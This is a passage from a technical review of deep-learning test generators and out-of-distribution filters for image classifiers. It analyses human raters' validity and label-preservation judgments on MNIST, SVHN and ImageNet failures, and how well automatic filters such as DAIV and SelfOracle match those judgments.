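Here *X* and *Y* are the two sets of outputs, with *m* and *n* members, and *k* is a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical outputs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.8 within the altered 5s, 0.7 within the 6s and 0.2 between the two, the MMD is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.7, or 1.1. If further mutations raise the similarity between the sets to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the MMD falls to 0.1, which means the network barely distinguishes the altered 5s from the 6s.

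An evolutionary search for low values keeps a population of 100 altered sets, combines and mutates the better ones, and stops after at most 30 rounds. Each of the ten classes has the other nine as targets, so there are 90 searches per network. The mutations are the kinds DeepHunter uses, such as rotation and brightness changes, but with stricter limits.

Turning 5s into something the network takes for 6s is risky, because the easiest route might be to draw real 6s. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the failures by hand. They drew 10,000 at random for each of ten networks and found the following shares valid:

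| Dataset | Valid failures |
|---|---|
| MNIST | at least 98.5% |
| FashionMNIST | at least 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | at least 98.7% |
| SVHN | at least 95.3% |

This is a much better check than DeepHunter's single figure because it covers only failures and gives a result for each dataset. However, Wang and colleagues were judging their own tool, and they do not report the number of raters or a rule for disagreements. They define a valid digit image as any image relevant to reading digits, so a 5 that had become a clean 6 would pass. The limits on mutation make such changes less likely, but the published percentages do not rule them out.

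They also did not report how many of the valid failures an OOD detector would reject. The paired images show that a filter can reject legible pictures, but not how often it does. The validity rates don't show this either, because a failure can be valid and still look like the training data.

Berend and colleagues, like Dola and colleagues, defend filtering by pointing out that a network's behaviour on unfamiliar images is not guaranteed, so a failure there is not clear evidence that the network was badly built. Riccio and Tonella also defend it, arguing that tests people cannot recognise as part of the task are an unreliable measure of the network's quality, though they acknowledge that validity is hard to formalise and therefore hard to check automatically.

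Their argument justifies removing unreadable images, which Wang and colleagues also want to exclude, but not legible ones that a detector flags as OOD. Failures on those legible images matter little only if the network will run behind a filter, as in the defensive network that Dola and colleagues outline. Wang and colleagues accept that such defences can catch many OOD errors.

Errors on inputs close to the training data can still be easy to catch. Wang and colleagues tried a defence that measures how easily an attack can change the network's answer, because wrong answers tend to be less stable. On the four networks where they could run a tool that uses a VAE to produce familiar-looking images, the defence caught between 97 and 100 per cent of that tool's errors, compared with 62 to 90 per cent of DeepHunter's under KMNC and 36 to 68 per cent of DistXplore's.

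### FuzzInsight and its 1.5 million failures

Publishing a validity rate has still not become standard practice. FuzzInsight, the 2026 tool that Vekariya and colleagues built on DeepHunter, produced 1,539,109 failures across four datasets:

| Dataset | Seeds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 163,327 |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 261,509 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 12,593 | 190,984 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 classes) | 7,400 | 923,289 |

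The paper does not report what share of these were judged valid by people. It mentions a "validity assessment report" in the accompanying data package and prints some examples, including a house number 6 that stays perfectly clear after a contrast change but that the network classifies as a 5.

A validity rate would be especially useful here because FuzzInsight does not use DeepHunter's pixel limits. CIFAR-100 alone has about 125 failures per seed. Vekariya and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes altered images hard for people to recognise, but CIFAR-100 images are also 32 by 32 pixels.

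Their other measurements show that the failures are unusual, but not whether they are legible. One is the average distance between the network's outputs for an image and the centre of that image's class, which was 1.8 to 3.5 times as large for the failures as for the original test images. Some increase was inevitable, because when a network misclassifies an image, its outputs are usually far from the centre of the correct class.

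Indirect evidence also suggests that many of the images kept some trace of their seeds' classes. After retraining on failures found with one coverage criterion, the networks gave the expected label to an average of 80 per cent of the failures found with other criteria. But the fuzzer drew on the same pool of seeds each time, so a network might have learned to recognise a particular seed under fog or blur, an advantage that a person seeing the image for the first time would not have.

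Raters could judge a random sample of 400 failures from each dataset instead of inspecting all of the roughly 1.5 million images. This would estimate the share they find valid to within about five percentage points.

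## Human raters judge five generators

Riccio and Tonella used human raters to check 1,080 failures from five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. They paid 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to say what each image showed. Earlier comparisons of generators had assumed that an altered image keeps its seed's label. This was the first study to test that assumption on several kinds of tool.

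The raters could read most of the images. Riccio and Tonella report in their conference slides that, on average across all tools and datasets, 88 per cent of the images were valid and 69 per cent of the valid ones still showed the class of their seed. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, only 38 per cent of the valid images still showed the seed's class.

### A hundred 5s and twenty pizzas

Each tool produced 100 failures for an MNIST classifier and 100 for an SVHN classifier, and all except DeepJanus produced 20 for an ImageNet classifier. Every digit seed was a 5 and every ImageNet seed was a pizza, because more classes would have taken too much computing time. The MNIST network was a small LeNet that Pei and colleagues had trained for DeepXplore. The SVHN network was All-CNN-A, with weights from Dola and colleagues' study. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella used VGG16, a much larger classifier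 from 2014.

They had to adapt some of the tools. Sinvad did not support ImageNet, so they gave it BigGAN, the generative network that Feature Perturbations already used for ImageNet. They retrained the generative network of Feature Perturbations for SVHN. They also changed DeepXplore to look for an error in one network instead of a disagreement among several. This may have made its images worse, because other networks no longer helped keep the digit from changing.

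Every tool had as much time as it needed to report the same number of failures, so all five would tie on the usual measure, which is that count. The study compares how good the failures are, but not how many real errors a tool finds in an hour.

### What the raters had to decide

Riccio and Tonella divided the images among 110 surveys, each containing images from all the tools. Two people answered each survey, and a typical rater saw about ten generated images. For the digits, the options were the ten classes and "Not a handwritten digit/house number". Listing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have been impractical, so raters had four options: pizza, the class the network had given, another real-world object, and no real-world object.

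Only workers with an approval rate above 95 per cent on the website could take part. Each survey also included an image with an obvious answer as an attention check, and Riccio and Tonella accepted answers only from people who got it right.

Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both raters gave it a class and as invalid if both rejected it. They discarded images that only one rater accepted, so the percentages below cover only images whose validity the raters agreed on. "Label kept" is a percentage of the valid images.

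| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

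Both raters rejected only 19 of the 500 MNIST images as meaningless, and 18 of those came from DeepXplore. On average, 81 per cent of the SVHN images were valid, compared with 96 per cent for MNIST. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably because the house numbers in SVHN are more complex images at a low resolution, which people find difficult to read.

DLFuzz had the highest or joint-highest validity on every dataset. This agrees with its developers' check of MNIST and ImageNet images. They had not tried SVHN, where the raters no longer recognized half of DLFuzz's valid images as 5s.

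### Failures that were correct answers

Sinvad's results on SVHN show how much label preservation matters. Both raters found 67 of its 100 images valid, but only about 6 of those still showed a 5, the seed's label. If one of the others now looks like a 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, Sinvad reports a failure even though the classification is correct, because it compares the output with the seed's label. If the network instead classifies that image as a 5, Sinvad misses a real error because the output matches the seed's label.

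Riccio and Tonella do not report how often the network agreed with the raters about the changed images. All-CNN-A classifies about 95 per cent of ordinary house numbers correctly. If it did equally well on these 61 images, it classified about 58 correctly, which would mean that more than half of Sinvad's reported failures on SVHN were correct answers.

Checking for unfamiliar images would not have helped, since both of the automatic filters in the study accepted every one of these images.

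### The share of true misclassifications

Multiplying validity by label preservation gives the share of failures that were true misclassifications, again leaving out the discarded images. (The published percentages are rounded, so the figures below can be off by a point.)

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 8% | 50% |
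| Feature Perturbations | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 5% | – |

Ranking the tools by how often their failures are genuine puts a different tool first on each dataset and gives a different order from ranking by validity alone. On SVHN, Sinvad falls from second for validity to fourth for genuine failures, while DeepXplore rises from fourth to first. On MNIST, DeepXplore produced nearly all the meaningless images, but its failures were genuine more often than those of Sinvad or Feature Perturbations, whose images were almost always readable.

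DeepXplore's lead over DLFuzz on SVHN could easily be due to chance. About 41 of the 68 DeepXplore images that raters agreed on were true misclassifications, compared with 35 of 73 for DLFuzz. DeepXplore's lead over Sinvad and DeepJanus is far too large to be due to chance.

DLFuzz's 99 per cent on MNIST is a solid result, but it concerns a narrow kind of error, caused by faint noise that a camera would rarely produce. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) object to this way of testing in *SINVAD*, arguing that when a few altered pixels fool a network, it is unclear whether the error matters or what a developer could do about it. A developer might reasonably prefer 50 real errors on new handwriting to 99 on noisy copies of old digits.

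### How much the discarded images matter

Riccio and Tonella report that the raters disagreed about only 22 of the 500 images on MNIST but 134 on SVHN.

| Generator (100 SVHN images each) | Both raters: valid | Both raters: invalid | Disputed | Possible share invalid | Confirmed true misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 52 | 16 | 32 | 16–48% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 70 | 3 | 27 | 3–30% | 35 |
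| Sinvad | 67 | 7 | 26 | 7–33% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 61 | 14 | 25 | 14–39% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 46 | 30 | 24 | 30–54% | 4 |

The last column applies the published label-preservation percentages to the number of valid images.

DeepXplore's published validity of 77 per cent means that 52 of the 68 undisputed images were valid. Counting the 32 disputed images as well, the invalid share would be between 16 per cent, if all of the disputed images were valid, and 48 per cent, if none were. The published percentage is equivalent to assuming that disputed images are valid as often as the others, which is probably too generous because people tend to disagree about images that are hard to read.

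Sinvad and DeepJanus rank below DeepXplore however the disputed images are counted. If all of those images were true misclassifications, Sinvad would have 32 and DeepJanus 28, compared with the 41 that the raters confirmed for DeepXplore. But the order of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations could change. Across all three datasets, the raters confirmed about half of the 1,080 reported failures.

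Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use a rating design that keeps this kind of uncertainty in the results. Raters can answer "Unsure", and the share of such answers becomes a measure of how ambiguous the images are. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

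$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Riccio and Tonella published only the rate of agreement, but kappa can be calculated from their counts. On SVHN, 72.6 per cent of individual ratings were "valid". Two people who answered "valid" at random at that rate would agree on 60 per cent of the images (0.726² + 0.274²). The real raters agreed on 73 per cent, so kappa is about 0.33. On MNIST they agreed on 96 per cent, compared with 89 per cent expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.61. A different pair of raters could therefore have rejected a rather different set of SVHN images, and the SVHN validity figures are much less reliable than the MNIST ones.

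### Too much pixel change

Riccio and Tonella found a different main cause of invalid images for each type of generator. Tools that alter pixels mainly produced invalid images by changing them too much, as in DeepXplore's nearly all-white and all-black images. In the DLFuzz paper, Guo, Jiang and colleagues measured an average distance of 8.26 between DeepXplore's MNIST images and their seeds, about thirty times the distance for DLFuzz. The raters' verdicts on MNIST fit that difference well. Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping the search once the accumulated changes take an image too far from its seed.

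Half of DLFuzz's SVHN inputs lost their labels, even though noise too faint to notice should not turn a 5 into another digit. The seeds may have been hard to read to begin with, and each such seed may have counted more than once, since DLFuzz can report several failures from one seed.

Riccio and Tonella do not report ratings of the unaltered seeds, which would have helped to settle this. If people also misread half the original house numbers, DLFuzz did not make them harder to read. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), a later study of Sinvad, did include real images. For some seeds, the raters found the real image more confusing than any of the altered versions, and even the researchers found a few of these real images dubious.

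### Careless moves in latent space

For generative tools, Riccio and Tonella blame breaks in the latent space and recommend changing latent vectors more carefully.

Lost labels are a more common problem for these tools, and at least part of the cause is the aim of the search. Kang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a score for an altered image *i* made from the seed $i_0$, which the program tries to make as small as possible:

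$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the network's answer has not changed} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*E* turns an image into its latent vector, so the search looks for the smallest move in latent space that changes the network's prediction. This produces images on the border between two classes. One of the printed examples could be read as a 4 or a 9.

Kang and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a sign that the tool is working. They argue in their 2024 paper that a search through all possible pixel combinations can fool a network with meaningless noise, while a search confined to realistic images cannot. In the second kind of search, only images that would also confuse people can confuse a good network. This reasoning makes sense for studying where a network's decision boundaries lie, but it conflicts with counting every changed answer as an error, because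 people may also see a different digit in the altered image.

The MNIST results fit this account. Sinvad kept 58 per cent of its labels and Feature Perturbations 54 per cent, close to the half expected if the images lay midway between a 5 and another digit. Sinvad's 9 per cent on SVHN needs another explanation, because images near a border should still look like 5s to many people.

Some seeds may have changed before the search began. Sinvad compresses each seed into a latent vector and rebuilds it, and the rebuilt picture may be different. In the 2024 paper, VAEs with small latent spaces rebuilt an unusual 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4 per cent on the originals to 59.5 per cent on images rebuilt by an advanced VAE and 32.6 per cent on images rebuilt by a simple one. If a rebuilt 5 already looks like a 1, the network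 can classify it as a 1 without any further change, and the tool will report a failure.

Riccio and Tonella think that Sinvad did badly on SVHN labels and ImageNet validity because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not restrict the generative network's internal values. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) describe a related safeguard in Feature Perturbations, which limits the total size of the changes to those values. They mention earlier tests with people, in which about 80 per cent of the images kept their label.

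Such limits can explain only some of the results. Feature Perturbations kept many more labels than Sinvad on SVHN, and all 20 of its ImageNet pictures were recognisable pizzas. But it kept slightly fewer labels than Sinvad on MNIST, and fewer of its SVHN images were valid.

More direct evidence comes from Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. They used another kind of generative network, StyleGAN2, and pulled each latent vector *w* towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

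$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi$ to 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and smaller values move it closer to its average. If one number in the vector is 7 and its average is 2, setting $\psi$ to 0.6 changes the 7 to 5. This is meant to keep the vector in regions that the network learned from many training images.

For each setting, people judged whether 25 images were plausible members of their class. On MNIST, they accepted 11 without the pull and 20 with $\psi$ at 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17. FashionMNIST had little room to improve, since people already accepted 23. These results support the idea that unusual regions of latent space produce many of the bad images, but the samples were small and the MNIST number did not rise steadily, since it was only 14 with $\psi$ at 0.7. The pull also made the MNIST images more alike, which reduces the variety that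 generative tools are supposed to provide.

The quality of the generative network also matters. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025) found that simple VAEs were good enough for MNIST, while diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, produced more valid failures on ImageNet.

### A poor drawing model

DeepJanus, which generates line drawings, did well only on subjects that suit them. On MNIST, about 93 per cent of its failures were true misclassifications. The raters saw a 5 in nearly all of the digits, even though searching near the frontier of the network's behaviour could easily have produced ambiguous ones.

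On SVHN, where the drawings kept only black-and-white outlines, the share fell to about 5 per cent. Two raters agreed that 30 of the 100 images showed no house number. Of the 46 that both found valid, only about four still showed a 5. The tool and the seed class were the same as on MNIST, so the most likely cause is that the drawings represent photographs poorly. Some of the drop may also come from seeds that were already hard to read.

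Riccio and Tonella propose combining two of the approaches. A generative tool would make new images, a validity check would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel-altering tool would then use the rest as seeds, adding only imperceptible noise. This should give more variety than adding noise to existing digits. Someone would still have to confirm what each new seed shows, since a wrong label would affect every failure generated from that seed.

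### How far the results carry

A 5 may not be typical of digits. In 2020, Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for each pair of MNIST classes and found that some pairs were much easier to confuse than others. They note that it is hard to draw a 3 that looks like a 4, but easy to draw a 4 that looks like a 9. A 5 needs only one extra stroke to become a 6, so generators might preserve the label more often for a digit with no such close neighbour. Pizza may be an easy class because people can often recognise it from its texture even when its shape is wrong.

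The ImageNet figures also rest on very few images. Sinvad's raters agreed on ten images and judged six of them valid, which gives its 60 per cent. They disagreed on another ten, so anything from 20 to 70 per cent of its output could be invalid. A tool with a true validity rate of 86 per cent would produce 20 valid images out of 20, the result for DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, about one time in twenty. Riccio and Tonella found no significant differences in label preservation on this dataset. Comparing every pair of tools on validity and on label preservation across all three datasets takes 52 tests, so with their 5 per cent threshold for each, two or three could appear significant by chance.

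The multiple-choice format probably made somewhat more images count as valid than should have. Validity requires a confident label, but the survey did not measure raters' confidence. Someone who thought a smudge was most likely a 5 could choose 5. Raters may also have come to expect 5s, since every generated digit in their survey had started as one. On ImageNet, "pizza" was always among the options, and "another real-world object" counted as valid even if the object belonged to none of the 1,000 classes.

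Two raters also cannot settle a disagreement by majority. The paper does not explain how it treated an image that one rater read as a 5 and the other as a 6. The image is valid because both raters saw a digit, but its correct label remains unclear.

All three networks were already old when the study appeared. It is harder to find clear images that a better classifier gets wrong. In an earlier human study of DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella found that failures were more likely to be invalid for a good network than for a poor one.

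## Where the filters and the human raters disagree

Riccio and Tonella also ran two automatic filters on the images they had shown to human raters: DAIV, the VAE filter from the 2021 study by Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, a VAE filter that chooses its threshold differently. On average, the filters agreed with the raters on 78 per cent of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

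The raters, however, found about nine in ten of these images valid. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than either filter did. The filters accepted 84 per cent of the images on average and the raters 88 per cent, but the two mostly rejected different images.

### How SelfOracle chooses its threshold

SelfOracle began as a warning system for self-driving cars. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained autoencoders to reconstruct camera frames from normal driving. A poorly reconstructed frame suggests the car has met unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain at night. In a simulator, the system predicted, up to six seconds ahead, 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road.

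The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image *x* and its rebuilt version *x′* over all *N* pixel values:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The threshold comes from the training images alone:

1. The program calculates the error for every training image.
2. It fits a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers, and it suits sums of squared errors.
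3. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, $\epsilon$, the share of ordinary images that the filter may wrongly reject.
4. The program places the threshold where that share of the curve lies above it, at $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$, where *F* gives the share of the curve below any value.

The curve fitted to one set of driving images had a shape parameter of 15, so the threshold is about 1.5 times the average error at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 1.7 times at 1 per cent, and 2.25 times at 0.01 per cent. Riccio and Tonella chose the very lenient rate of 0.01 per cent, which would flag about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Stocco and Calzana found that rates below 1 per cent made their system useless for driving, because it then raised hardly any alarms, true or false.

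DAIV's threshold depends on a second dataset that represents invalid inputs. SelfOracle needs no such dataset, but its false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary images. Testers cannot use that rate to predict how many legible but noisy digits the filter will reject, or how many meaningless images it will accept.

The filters also treat faint noise differently. DAIV heavily penalizes grey pixels in a background that is always black. SelfOracle's decoder gives each pixel a single value, without a spread, so a pixel that is 0.2 too bright adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors wherever it is.

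### The sums behind the 78 per cent

The paper gives separate counts for each tool, covering only the 914 images whose validity both raters agreed on. Adding these counts up by dataset shows what the filters rejected.

| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 478 | 366 | 70 |
| Invalid to the raters | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| DAIV: images rejected | 138 | 118 | 0 |
| DAIV: rejected images that were invalid to the raters | 0 | 40 | 0 |
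| DAIV: invalid images accepted | 19 | 30 | 6 |
| SelfOracle: images rejected | 60 | 76 | 0 |
| SelfOracle: rejected images that were invalid to the raters | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| SelfOracle: invalid images accepted | 19 | 41 | 6 |
| Agreement with the raters, DAIV | 67% | 70% | 91% |
| Agreement with the raters, SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Agreement if a program accepted everything | 96% | 81% | 91% |

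Over all three datasets, DAIV agreed with the raters on 70 per cent of the images and SelfOracle on 81 per cent. A filter that accepted every image would have agreed with them on 90 per cent. The published figure of 78 per cent is the mean of six averages, one for each filter on each dataset, so ImageNet has a third of the weight with only 70 images. Neither filter rejected any of those 70.

Most of the agreement between the filters and the human raters comes from images that nearly any method would accept. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle.

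Both filters discarded many valid images but made the set of failures only slightly cleaner. DAIV discarded 216 of the 819 valid images, about a quarter, and lowered the share of invalid images from 10.4 to 8.4 per cent. SelfOracle discarded 107 valid images and lowered the share to 8.5 per cent.

The paper's figures for DLFuzz on MNIST are inconsistent. In its summary, SelfOracle accepts 85 of the 100 images, but in the comparison with the raters it accepts all 99 on which the raters agreed. If the summary is right, SelfOracle rejected at least 14 more valid images than the table above counts, and its agreement with the raters on MNIST was about 80 per cent. The two counts for DAIV on the same images differ by only a few.

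### Noise and darkness on MNIST

On MNIST, neither filter rejected any of the 19 images that the raters found invalid. DAIV rejected 138 images, and a random selection of that size would probably have included five or six of the 19.

Most of the images that the filters wrongly rejected came from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which can alter every pixel. Riccio and Tonella blame the slightly grey backgrounds these tools often leave, which people ignore. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz images on which the raters agreed, all of them legible. SelfOracle tolerated DLFuzz's noise much better, as expected from how it scores pixels, but both filters rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's images.

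DeepXplore produced 18 of the 19 invalid MNIST images and 16 of the 70 invalid SVHN images, so its output is a good test of whether a filter can separate valid images from invalid ones.

| DeepXplore images | Invalid to the raters, among those the filter accepted | Invalid to the raters, among those the filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DAIV | 18 of 28 | 0 of 65 |
| MNIST, SelfOracle | 18 of 33 | 0 of 60 |
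| SVHN, DAIV | 6 of 27 | 10 of 41 |
| SVHN, SelfOracle | 16 of 67 | 0 of 1 |

On MNIST, the filters tended to accept DeepXplore's unreadable images and reject its legible ones. A developer who kept only the images DAIV accepted would have had a mostly unreadable set and discarded 65 legible digits.

The paper doesn't identify the 18 invalid images, but it describes some of DeepXplore's output as almost completely white or black. The ones that passed were probably nearly black. Most of an ordinary MNIST image is black, so a VAE can very accurately rebuild an image with hardly any digit left. A nearly white image should be much harder to rebuild.

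### Black-and-white house numbers

DAIV's seemingly better result on SVHN comes mostly from DeepJanus images, all of which it rejected. Of the 118 SVHN images DAIV rejected, the raters judged 40 invalid, and 30 of those came from DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected all but one of the DeepJanus images, and all 29 of its correct rejections were among them.

DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines look nothing like the colour photographs the filters were trained on, but the raters could still see a house number in 46 of the 76 outlines on which they agreed. The filters responded to the drawing style, which was the same in readable and unreadable outlines.

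The other four tools produced 40 invalid SVHN images between them. DAIV rejected ten of these, all from DeepXplore, and SelfOracle rejected none. Even among DeepXplore's images, DAIV hardly distinguished invalid from valid, since 24 per cent of the images it rejected were invalid, compared with 22 per cent of those it accepted.

The filters also differed on DeepXplore's SVHN images. SelfOracle accepted 99 of the 100, while DAIV accepted 51. Riccio and Tonella attribute this mainly to how the filters' VAEs were trained. DAIV placed about half the images closer to CIFAR-10, its stand-in for invalid inputs, than to ordinary house numbers.

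### ImageNet, where everything passed

Both filters accepted all 80 ImageNet images, including four from Sinvad and two from DeepXplore that both raters found meaningless. ImageNet contains so many kinds of photograph that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any texture. The VAE can therefore reconstruct each patch of a Sinvad image even when the patches do not form an object.

DAIV's second dataset was also a problem. Riccio and Tonella followed the advice of Dola and colleagues to use images of the same size that show different things, and chose photographs of celebrities' faces. The VAE also rebuilt many of the faces well, so the scores for the two datasets overlapped and no threshold could separate them cleanly. Riccio and Tonella conclude that the second dataset needs different visual features as well as different subjects, which is difficult when the first dataset already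 contains nearly every feature.

The 91 per cent agreement on ImageNet therefore shows only that most of the images were valid, since a filter that accepted every image would have scored the same.

### Why unfamiliar images can score well

Machine-learning researchers had already found that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to new images of the kind they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* measured this in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits a model needs to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but 2.39 for house numbers. Trained on clothes, it needed 2.96 bits for new clothes and 1.83 for handwritten digits. VAEs and PixelCNNs showed the same effect.

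Glow assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10, but the reverse did not happen when it was trained on house numbers. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect is especially common when the new images are simpler than the training images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the most probable images under a model can differ from the images it would typically produce. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But typical sequences have about 600 heads, so anyone who saw all heads would suspect a different coin. The paper therefore proposes testing whether the likelihoods of new inputs are typical for the model,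 instead of only checking that they are high enough. The test detected the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases.

Images simpler than the training data can score too high. Dola and colleagues avoided this problem for images of clothes by choosing MNIST and SVHN, whose digits are simpler than clothes. But their filter, DAIV, may still accept a digit with most of its strokes missing, because that image is simpler than the training images and DAIV rejects only images that score too low.

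*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* describes another mismatch. Researchers use "out of distribution" both for inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, such as clothes shown to a digit classifier, and for familiar subjects under changed conditions, such as blur or altered brightness, which still have a correct label. Most noisy digits are the second kind. DAIV's threshold comes from the first kind, but testers apply it to the second.

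### The second filter in the 2021 study

Dola and colleagues repeated their check with PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual pixel values gives the image's likelihood directly. They set the threshold as they had for the VAE, with images of clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs as the invalid inputs.

| | VAE filter | PixelCNN++ filter |
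|---|---|---|
| MNIST: real digits rejected | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: clothes accepted | 1.42% | 0.56% |
| MNIST: DLFuzz images rejected | 36–46% on three networks, under 1% on one | 100% |
| SVHN: real house numbers rejected | 2.4% | 2% |
| SVHN: photographs accepted | 6.19% | 10.66% |
| SVHN: DLFuzz images rejected | 9–20% | over 60% |

PixelCNN++ rejected fewer DeepXplore images than the VAE did. On MNIST, it still rejected a high share of the images made with the light and occlusion settings, but none of the blackout images. Both filters rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

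The paper says that the two filters follow the same trend, which is true of DeepConcolic but not of DLFuzz on MNIST. On every MNIST network, most of DLFuzz's images were valid according to the VAE, but none were valid according to PixelCNN++.

A filter can do better on the standard test, telling digits from clothes, but worse at what testers want it for, judging whether generated inputs are valid. PixelCNN++ was the better of the two filters on the standard test, but its results for DLFuzz were further from human judgment. Raters later agreed on 99 DLFuzz digits and found all of them valid, though those digits came from a different run of the tool.

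The likely reason is again the black background. After a long row of black pixels, the next pixel in an MNIST image is almost always black, so PixelCNN++ should give even a faint grey a very low probability. If it gives each grey pixel a hundredth of the probability of a black one, 300 grey pixels make the image $100^{300}$ times less likely, although a person would barely notice the difference.

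### Later comparisons with people

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* compared reconstruction error with human judgments of validity on two other sets of images. One had 6,493 photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial rain, fog or snow, and the other had 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between a VAE's error and the human judgments was 0.02 on the first set and −0.09 on the second, so the error was almost useless for predicting them. The study used the same VAE design for both sets and suggests that tuning it to each set might have helped.

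Measures that compared an altered image with its original did better. The best, which compares features extracted by another network, had a correlation of 0.78 with validity on the power-grid images. On CIFAR-10 the strongest correlation was only −0.28, for a measure of how much the two images differ. A test generator that starts from a seed could use such measures because it has the original image, but DAIV and SelfOracle don't use the seed.

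Comparing an image with an original does not guarantee that the image is valid, however. Merabishvili and colleagues showed people MNIST digits that had already passed an automatic screen based on the classifier's confidence and on similarity between images. Without the pull towards the average latent vector, people rejected 14 of the 25 images.

SelfOracle did better in *XMutant* (2025), at least at ranking tools. The study's generator moves the control points of a drawn digit, as DeepJanus does, but uses heat maps of the network's attention to choose which points to move. SelfOracle accepted about 95 per cent of the new generator's failures, while its acceptance rate for DeepJanus's failures fell steeply as the number of mutations grew. Ten human raters also preferred the new generator's digits. They found about 90 per cent of them valid, but only about 70 per cent kept their label, and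 SelfOracle could not detect the label changes.

The false-alarm rate in that comparison is uncertain. *XMutant* gives it as 0.05 per cent and says that this matches the original study, but Riccio and Tonella used 0.01 per cent. *XMutant* also gives the validity threshold as 95 per cent, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A stricter threshold or the larger number of mutations could help explain why SelfOracle rejected many DeepJanus digits in this comparison after accepting all 100 in the earlier study.

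### What is left of the 2021 shares

The human verdicts suggest that some, but not all, of the shares reported in 2021 were too high. The table compares the original figures with DAIV's later verdicts and those of the raters, who saw different images from the same tools.

| Tool and dataset | Invalid in 2021, VAE filter | Rejected by DAIV in the later study | Invalid to the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
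| DLFuzz, MNIST | 36–46% on three networks, under 1% on one | 59 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| DeepXplore, MNIST | under 1% to over 90%, depending on the setting | 65 of 93 | 18 of 93 |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 9–20% | 0 of 73 | 3 of 73 |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | varied with the setting | 41 of 68 | 16 of 68 |
| DeepConcolic, both | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The filter most clearly overestimates the share of invalid inputs for DLFuzz on MNIST, where it rejected valid images because of faint noise. The figure of over 90 per cent invalid for DeepXplore's occlusion setting is probably also too high, because a small grey patch often leaves a digit readable. The light setting is harder to judge, since it can turn an image completely white.

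DeepXplore's blackout figure of under 1 per cent may be too low. Blackout only darkens MNIST images, and the filter is poor at detecting missing strokes. Riccio and Tonella do not separate their results by setting, so it is unclear how many of the 18 invalid digits came from blackout.

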